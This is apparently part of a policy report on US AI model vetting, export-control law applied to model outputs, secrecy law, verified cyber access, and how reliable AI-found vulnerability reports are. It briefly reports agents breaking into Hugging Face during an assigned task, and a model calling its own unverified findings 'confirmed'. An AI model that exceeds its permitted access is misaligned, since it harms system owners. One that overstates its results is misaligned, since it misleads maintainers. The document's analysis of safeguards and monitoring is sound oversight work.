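The preview also began more than a month before the framework was ready, so OpenAI accepted a delay under rules the government hadn't finished writing. The delay lasted only 12 days, and it may have given the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. But no public evidence shows what the government learned in that time or why it was then satisfied.

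### Seven unpublished pages

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was not classified but refused to describe it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said the White House wasn't going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day, the White House went through the framework with staff from the leading technology companies.

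Some of the framework's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to models with downloadable weights. The exemption has a practical reason, which is that those models were less capable than the best American ones. But they are catching up, and their developers can't recall them. If the exemption stays, a downloadable model could cross the NSA's threshold without review, while a weaker model that its developer could switch off at any time would have to wait for review.

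Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents on 1 September. It asked for the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests or the threshold.

The government sent 132 pages in September, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of a further 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

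- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the system
- 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview.

The administration says releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and that the draft order is covered by legal and presidential privilege. The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies only to classified information, so either the official was wrong, or part of the framework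 was already classified, or someone classified it later. No court ruling on the refusal has been reported.

The reasons for secrecy are better for some parts of the system than for others.

| Part | Status | Case for keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Classified | Strong, because developers could train on them and some may reveal real weaknesses |
| Threshold | Classified | Mixed, because the reasoning may draw on intelligence but a general description need not |
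| Framework | Withheld | Weak, because the large AI companies have already seen it |
| Criteria for partners | None published | Weak, because applicants need to know them |
| Names of partners | Withheld | Fairly strong, because attackers could try to steal access from them |

The companies that have seen the framework also gain an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked in October how much the industry had influenced the framework.

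### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system normally requires a company to get permission before selling something, and penalises it for selling without that permission. By that definition, the order itself does not create one. A developer can legally decline to take part, and section 3 contains no penalty.

Critics think the government's actions matter more than the order's wording. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's Center for American Progress article argues that the June order against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion, describing the voluntary programme as involuntary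 in practice. A&O Shearman, which has less of a political stake, thought companies might find it hard to refuse because refusing could damage their reputation and bring national security scrutiny.

The administration's statements give the critics some support. In June, one official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. That requirement is close to a licence and hard to reconcile with the word "voluntary".

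The evidence is still thin. The government restricted Anthropic's models after their release for reasons it linked to their safeguards, not because Anthropic had skipped a framework that didn't yet exist. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. A clearer test would be a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that developers never call the government's bluff, partly because they fear what officials would do and partly because their own models alarm them. As long as that continues, a request will differ little from a requirement for them in practice.

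Leicht also expects the pressure to become harder to see. Once the NSA has a model for four weeks, officials can delay its release without banning it, by running the tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. A formal licensing law would probably at least set deadlines, require reasons for refusals and allow appeals.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a more favourable view of the order. It argues that a government benchmark is a sounder basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order by President Biden that Trump revoked. A government that can't measure what a model does has to rely on the developer's word or act on a few worrying examples, as the US government seems to have done in June. The NSA's test could be a clear improvement if it is a good test, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

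### What Europe and Britain publish

The European Union has taken a more open approach. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The cyber risk covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making such attacks much easier for people with little skill, and by automating the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits.

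Under the Code, each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, so there is no single threshold. Companies report to the Commission's AI Office, but the full reports are not public. A developer therefore knows what it has to assess but may still be unsure whether the AI Office will agree with its assessment. The Code also leaves room for disagreements like the one between the two analysts over OpenAI's "hardened" targets.

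Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the EU's AI Act, which the Code helps companies follow, also binds companies that don't sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. This is much more formal power than Executive Order 14409 gives anyone. A company that thinks the Commission has misused this power can challenge it in court, citing a published law.

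Britain's AISI, by contrast, publishes detailed test results. Its reports name the models and describe the simulated networks, the number of attempts and the main limitations, which is enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust a score. But AISI depends on developers for early access to their models and has no legal power to block a release. It also doesn't turn its scores into a legal threshold, so a developer can release a model despite a worrying result.

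The NSA could publish its results in a similar form. For example, it could report that a model took over a defended network in seven of ten attempts, without naming the network or explaining the method. This would give rival developers some idea of where the threshold lies, and independent researchers could try to reproduce the result on their own networks.

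## Whether a model's answer can be controlled as an export or a secret

Executive Order 14409 gives the government no power to block a model's release, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic. That law covers information as well as goods, so in principle a single answer from a model could count as an export. But export rules mainly restrict what foreigners may receive. The government would need secrecy law to keep an answer from everyone, and most secrecy law applies only to the government's own information.

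### Information as an export

The main US export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, a Pentagon export control office, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take any form, including a drawing, a table or a conversation.

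Most technology can go to most countries without a licence. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the main limit, which is that BIS controls technology "required" for items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive items. The regulations define "required" technology as the part peculiarly responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. Suppose a machine tool is listed because it is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. The method of achieving that accuracy might need a licence, but instructions for wiring the power switch would not.

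Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (December 2025) concludes that export controls can cover a single model answer, because it makes no difference who or what produced the information. A design for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked file. The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to trick the models. Working with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a stricter set of rules for military items, they judged that every model had produced information those rules probably control. The institute kept the categories of weapon secret, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct, though the legal argument requires only one correct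 answer.

If a model's answer is an export, Just Security argues that the exporter must be the company that runs the model and gives users access, because the foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on fault, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

A company can argue that its model learned from public material, since published information is outside the EAR. Just Security argues in response that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a private answer to one person isn't a publication. Both points are sound, but they don't help the government if what the model explained is already on a public website.

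The rules also depend on the reader's nationality and location, which a provider can't reliably check. In Just Security's example, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as an export if a South African reads it in the United States, and be off limits to a Russian in Russia.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) applies this reasoning to hacking. The Control List includes some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that someone needs to develop or use them is "arguably" technology. The argument applies only to hacking tools on the list, and finished exploits are not on it.

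### The rules on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control, and then each write their own laws. In 2013 it added controls related to "intrusion software", a category that many exploits fit. Intrusion software is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take or change data or make the device run an outsider's instructions.

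The controls apply to systems and software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. The negotiators were mainly worried about companies that sell spying systems to governments, and didn't want to stop researchers from exchanging samples of malicious code. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that the American version does not cover finished exploits or information about the discovery of a vulnerability.

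The cyber export controls don't cover a working exploit that a model writes for a beginner, but the model's explanation of how to write one may count as controlled technology. This is odd because the beginner can do more damage, sooner, with the finished exploit.

Security researchers complained that even the controls on technology would stop them from warning foreign vendors about flaws. The Wassenaar countries responded in 2017 by exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", and BIS later added these exemptions to the American rules. They cover information given to people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack, provided it is given for that purpose.

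A separate licence exception lets exporters send controlled cyber items to most of the world without applying for permission. Under eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, it does not apply to:

- the most heavily sanctioned countries
- government users in a longer list of countries, with a few exceptions
- most private users in countries such as China and Russia, although banks, insurers and hospitals there can still receive hacking-related items, as can people fixing flaws
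- anyone, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the item will be used against a system without its owner's permission.

### Three of the test cases under these rules

An explanation of a published flaw (case A) is outside the EAR if it repeats what is already public. A model may word the explanation in a new way, but BIS also says the cyber controls do not cover identifying vulnerable products or describing attackers' techniques.

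The cyber controls don't cover the code of a working exploit for a patched flaw (case B), but they might cover the model's explanation of it. If the model explains, step by step, how it worked backwards from the patch to the exploit, and nobody has published that method, the explanation could be technology for developing intrusion software. A hospital's security contractor in Germany could receive it without a licence, but a stranger in China probably could not, even if both typed exactly the same question.

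For a zero-day (case C), the cyber controls cover neither the discovery nor the code that proves it, and they exempt an explanation sent to the vendor. The exemption applies even if the vendor is a private Chinese company, which must then tell its government about the flaw within two days. The cyber controls also would not stop a laboratory from selling the bare exploit to someone else abroad. Other parts of the EAR could, for example if the buyer were under sanctions or worked for Chinese military intelligence. BIS also warns that military offensive exploits may fall under the ITAR, but an exploit for an ordinary web server could be useful to both militaries and criminals.

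So these rules are a poor way to separate dangerous cyber output from the rest. They exempt the exploit, which does the damage, and otherwise depend mostly on who receives the information and why. They are even less useful when a model itself breaks into a network (case D), because BIS says the EAR don't control services or hacking as such.

### The letter to Anthropic

In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it gave foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, in private and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. Just Security's *Legal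 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to deny access to all foreign nationals.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

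Neither provision fits the order well. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to every foreign person, including Canadian civilians. Commerce could argue that a spy might pose as a Canadian, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. Even so, the firm found no precedent for using the rule against all foreign persons.

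Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had gone through the public notice and interagency consultation that the statute requires for emerging technology controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the department's "is informed" letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He was comparing "is informed" letters with ordinary licence applications, which doesn't answer the question about public notice.

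The department has not explained why it restricted whole models instead of dangerous outputs, but there are practical reasons. To restrict outputs, officials would have had to describe answers that did not exist yet, and Anthropic would have had to classify each answer in seconds, a job that Just Security says can take an expert hours. An order based on the existing cyber controls would also have allowed finished exploits, which were among the outputs officials feared most. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have wanted to deal with the offensive outputs without claiming authority over AI models in general. If so, the restriction was very broad, since foreigners also lost help with ordinary tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets.

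Mayer Brown proposes that BIS instead publish the technical features that make a model a concern, using its temporary category for sensitive items that aren't yet on its list. Every developer would then have the same notice of the threshold, which neither the June letter nor the NSA's classified test provides.

### Access to a model

Suppose an engineer in Paris asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula. The model's weights stay on a server in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border. Exporting a spreadsheet formula doesn't require a licence, so to justify stopping her, the Commerce Department has to argue that letting her use the model is itself an export.

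According to Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, an unofficial copy of the text, the regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law calls the second a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to that person's home country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing.

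Harvard Law Review argues that using Fable 5 does not reveal its weights, design or source code to the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that all three are still on the agency's website.

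BIS addressed an even closer example in its answers about the cyber rules. A security professional asked about running penetration testing software on an American server for clients overseas, and BIS replied that this "is not an 'export' subject to the EAR". A hosted model that tests a foreign client's network does much the same thing. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but courts generally expect it to explain why, and the letter contained no explanation.

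Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS could already do that.

The best argument for Commerce concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and uses the answers to train another model. Access to a model can therefore give away some of its technology over time, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is fair, though distillation may be much easier to do at scale. But the distillation argument would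 support limits on bulk use more than a ban on one engineer's question.

The order had a firmer basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because showing them the weights is probably a release of technology, if the weights are controlled at all. Yet when the department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people it exempted.

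### The lawsuit that ended early

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have tested these arguments. Legion, a start-up that makes litigation software, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that it sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

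Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions. With access restored, the company had little to gain from continuing. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case "was never just about Legion", but no court ruled on whether access is an export.

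The department has not given up its theory. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on the risks "now presented" by the models and did not suggest that the order had been unlawful. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. An order that lasts less than three weeks can do a lot of commercial damage and still end before a judge reaches the main question. American courts can sometimes decide a short-lived dispute that is likely to recur, but someone has to continue the lawsuit.

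### China's proposed controls

China took the opposite approach to access when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The engineer in Paris could therefore use a restricted Chinese model online, but its developer would need permission to install a copy in a French data centre.

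Some of the proposals deal directly with hacking. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The core technology of a large model would also be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

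- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The exemptions are better suited to stopping foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology while still selling them access to it. A foreign criminal who gets malicious code from a Chinese chatbot would apparently not trigger the export controls, though other Chinese laws might apply. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so it would not restrict a hacking model that anyone can already download.

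The line is at least easier to apply than the American one, because a company knows whether it has installed a model on a foreign server but may not know its users' nationalities. The interim registration system was also working within a week. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release and license models overseas by 22 October. But the exemption for online access may not last. AsiaOne relays a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

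### What the government can make secret

Export law does little to keep a discovery secret. An American company can tell other American companies about it, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes most information from the Export Administration Regulations once it is freely available to the public.

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, and officials must determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

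A mathematical weakness in widely used cryptography (case E) would easily pass most of this test. The listed categories include cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security, and the possible damage is obvious. But if a private laboratory finds the weakness with its own money and computers, the government doesn't own or control the finding. The NSA could classify its own report on the weakness, but that wouldn't make the laboratory's notes classified.

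A contract could change this, because research the NSA paid for would be information produced for the government. The security clearances that the agency was reportedly considering in December could also matter, because people with clearances sign agreements not to reveal classified information. Clearances would make it easier for the NSA to bring a company's researchers into a classified project, though a clearance would not by itself turn the company's independent discovery into a government secret.

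The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, even if a private person came up with it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional.

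The Act doesn't apply to cryptography. Congress could pass a similar law for code-breaking, which could apply even to a mathematician who solves a problem on a blackboard. Such a law would be much more disruptive than the Act, because few people do private research on hydrogen bombs, while thousands of students and engineers look for weaknesses in ciphers, and the security of those ciphers depends on that work.

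The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work on cryptography. If a defence agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. The government withdrew it within months after a public outcry. According to a guide from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, information under an invention secrecy order is also a type of technical data under ITAR, the US military export rules.

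But the patent office learns of an invention only when someone applies for a patent. A laboratory that has broken a cipher has little reason to apply, because it would have to describe the attack to officials and US law doesn't allow patents on mathematics alone.

The EAR may therefore be the law that comes closest to covering case E. In its answers on the cyber rules, BIS places software with code-breaking functions, and the technology for developing it, in the encryption category. A laboratory might need a licence, or a suitable exception, before explaining an unpublished attack to a colleague in London, but it could probably publish the mathematics without asking BIS. So the secrecy around the December findings seems to depend mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to it.

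### The free-speech objection

If a laboratory did want to publish, an order to stop it would raise a First Amendment problem. The amendment protects scientific writing, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks. Two cases from the 1990s tested whether this protection extends to computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in his favour, holding that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The panel also objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision and no review by a court. The full court withdrew the ruling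 so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. Because the ruling was withdrawn, *Bernstein* is influential but not a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Posting them could count as an export because foreigners could download them. BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* still defines export to include "causing the downloading" of controlled encryption software. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit agreed with Junger that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said that code is functional, and that the government's interest in national security could sometimes outweigh the protection. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

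The government usually replies by pointing to that functional side. A computer can run a program immediately, whereas a recipe for poison can't hurt anyone until a person follows it. In 2001, another appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any ideas it expressed.

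The EAR make this distinction for guns. Published information is normally free of control, but a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm stays controlled even after someone posts it online. That rule has not settled the constitutional question. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a Texas federal court decision, records that the government asked the court to dismiss a challenge over such files because a different agency's rules no longer covered them.

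The free-speech argument is strongest for an explanation of a published flaw (case A) and weakest for a break-in (case D), because that is conduct, not speech. A ready-to-run exploit (case B) is somewhere in between. A paper on a broken cipher (case E) looks like pure speech, even though it could do more damage than most exploits.

Model outputs also raise the question of whose speech they are. A laboratory that publishes a model's discovery is speaking for itself, but it is less clear who is speaking when a chatbot answers a user. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Users may still have their own claim, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Legion made a related argument that Fable 5's answers were "informational materials". US sanctions law protects such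 materials, but Harvard Law Review points out that the statute behind the EAR has no equivalent limit.

AI also makes the distinction between explaining and doing less useful. In 1999, someone who read a paper on how to break a cipher might have needed months and considerable skill to write a program that did it. Today a reader may be able to give the paper to a model and have working code the same day. Controlling only the program would then delay an attacker by just a few hours, but extending the rule to the paper would restrict the kind of writing that the First Amendment protects most.

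## Judging individual outputs

To apply any of these rules, someone has to decide whether the rule covers a particular output. A law or company policy can specify the facts that matter, such as who will use an exploit and against whom, but the output rarely contains enough of them to decide.

### The same code in different hands

Suppose a model writes a script that tries 500 common passwords on a company's staff accounts. The script is part of a routine test if the company hired the person running it under a signed contract, and part of a crime otherwise. A reviewer who sees only the code can't tell whether that contract exists.

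An output's importance can also change after the model produces it. A zero-day exploit (case C) becomes a case B when the vendor releases a patch, and is closer to a classroom example once almost every machine has the patch. Other outputs become more important. A hobbyist might ask about a weakness in an obscure file-transfer library, and the answer would hardly matter until a maker of insulin pumps built that library into its product. A provider that had correctly judged the answer unimportant at the time would have no reason to review it again.

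*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that most sensitive requests fall into a grey zone, where the same answer is harmful or harmless depending on who asked and why. A filter that reads only the request and the answer will make mistakes in this zone, refusing legitimate users if it is strict and helping attackers if it is loose. Models consider what users say about themselves, but anyone can falsely claim to be a penetration tester.

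Wybitul proposes getting the context from a source that is harder to fake. A classifier would sort the model's output into risk categories, and the system would then check whether the user has the credentials for that category. General programming would need none. Advanced cybersecurity, meaning anything beyond the most basic textbooks, would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone there. The model would answer borderline requests while the provider kept a more detailed record, and it would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

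He also suggests building the classifier into the model. Developers would train a small module only on material from a risky field, so its activation would show that the model was drawing on that material. This would avoid relying on a separate monitor less capable than the model it checks. Nobody has shown that this works in a large model.

The paper reports no experiments and leaves the choice of credentials and categories to later work, so it does less than its title suggests. But its main argument is sound, and the large AI companies have adopted much of it.

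### What verified access adds

OpenAI started a programme of this kind in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could precede either a repair or an attack. By April, the company was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

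OpenAI's programme, now part of a product called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as checking code and analysing malware, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits, and OpenAI generally limits it to organisations. The company considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely.

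Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an individual has to pass a government ID check and log in with a physical security key. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account remotely, but it doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the account.

Authorisation is a bigger gap. An ID check can confirm an applicant's identity, but not that a particular hospital has hired her to attack its network this week. OpenAI's rules treat dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks permission or exceeds it. An ID check can't establish any of these facts, so the company relies on legal promises from users and on monitoring what they do.

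The monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI says it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when customers reach its models through another company's platform. It may also limit access for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

The identity checks can fail too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, according to OpenAI's help pages. Those pages don't give the number of accounts or indicate whether anyone misused one.

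A check on institutions might have exposed the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which only pretended to work for a security firm. A foreign intelligence service could pose a harder problem, because it can afford to secretly set up a real security company with an office, staff and clients, which the same check might approve.

Checking users' identities does not help when the model itself misbehaves. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's own staff had set the agents' task and would have passed any identity check.

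Verified access is still worth having because it stops many casual criminals, who won't want to prove their identity before asking for an exploit, and it leaves a name to follow up if something goes wrong. But it shuts out some people who do useful work. A volunteer who maintains an important program alone can apply for Blue but generally not for Red, and Daybreak isn't available in every region.

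### Whether the output works

A model can produce exploit code that looks right but does nothing, so someone has to check whether it works before judging how dangerous it is.

To check whether an exploit works, a tester has to install the right version of the target software on an isolated machine, run the code and work out what happened. For an industrial controller, the tester may need to buy the device. A program may crash for a reason unrelated to the supposed flaw, and *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on building verified exploits for websites, notes that it can be difficult to tell whether a candidate exploit triggered the vulnerability. A failed test isn't conclusive either, since the exploit might work on a slightly different version.

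Running the exploit also doesn't show whether an attacker could use it in practice. *AXE* (2026), which describes a tool for confirming reported flaws, explains that maintainers have to consider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and what other conditions the attack requires. For example, a model might find a real flaw in a hospital's scheduling software that only someone already logged in as an administrator can trigger. The exploit would work in a test but give that administrator no capabilities they didn't already have.

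*Ulysses* estimates that roughly half of a sample of published security advisories lacked a working demonstration. Some of those flaws are surely real, so a missing demonstration is a reason to doubt a report but not to dismiss it.

Good writing makes false reports harder to spot. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations were wrong. It also warns that a model may present an already fixed flaw as a new discovery because its training data described the fix. If the developers fixed the flaw without announcing it, checking public lists of flaws won't reveal the mistake.

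### What happened at curl

The best-documented case of AI-written vulnerability reports comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), written in July 2025 by curl's lead developer, says that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", false reports that looked professional. Only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project was getting about two reports a week and paid rewards for real flaws.

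Stenberg tried several remedies. According to the Linux news site LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

The reports then improved quickly. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) cites curl's own figures, which show that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 16% by April. By the autumn, curl had received hundreds of reports over a few months, all of them involving AI. Stenberg wrote that slop had practically gone, and his new problem was "high volume, high quality".

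"High quality" doesn't mean that most reports describe vulnerabilities. Three reviews of curl in 2026 had similar results.

| Review | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, May | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 |
| An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

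The first row comes from Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Stenberg was amused that the AI had called its own findings confirmed. The second row comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and its count might have risen later.

The November review is the most informative because Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* explains what happened to all 45 findings. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The suggested fix for the last one would have created the vulnerability that the finding warned about. So the scanner found real defects in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were security problems. The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier.

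The software runs almost everywhere, so analysts who judged these findings only by how widely people use it might have sent 45 urgent warnings about flaws that hardly threaten anyone.

### How often findings hold up elsewhere

Anthropic's own figures look much better. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them valid and agreed on the severity of 62.4%.

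The contrast with curl comes partly from the definition of "valid". Anthropic explains on its dashboard that a true positive can be a bug that the maintainers don't consider a vulnerability, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. The November scan of curl would also have scored about 90% by a similar standard. Curl is also unusually well tested, so it has fewer serious flaws left to find.

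Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's published records. He also noted that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed only 202. This comparison is less informative because repairing software takes longer than withdrawing a report, and more than 2,000 other findings were still waiting for a confirmed fix.

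In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier objects to the missing details, complaining that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. But until it can release them, outsiders have to rely on a count of flaws, and what that count means depends on who rated them.

Liu and colleagues studied a much wider range of software, examining nearly 121,000 bug reports that 101 open-source projects had received since the start of 2024. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated "reproducers", the steps or code that should make a bug appear, compared with 5.14% of other reproducers. But among AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the share accepted rose by nearly five percentage points per quarter.

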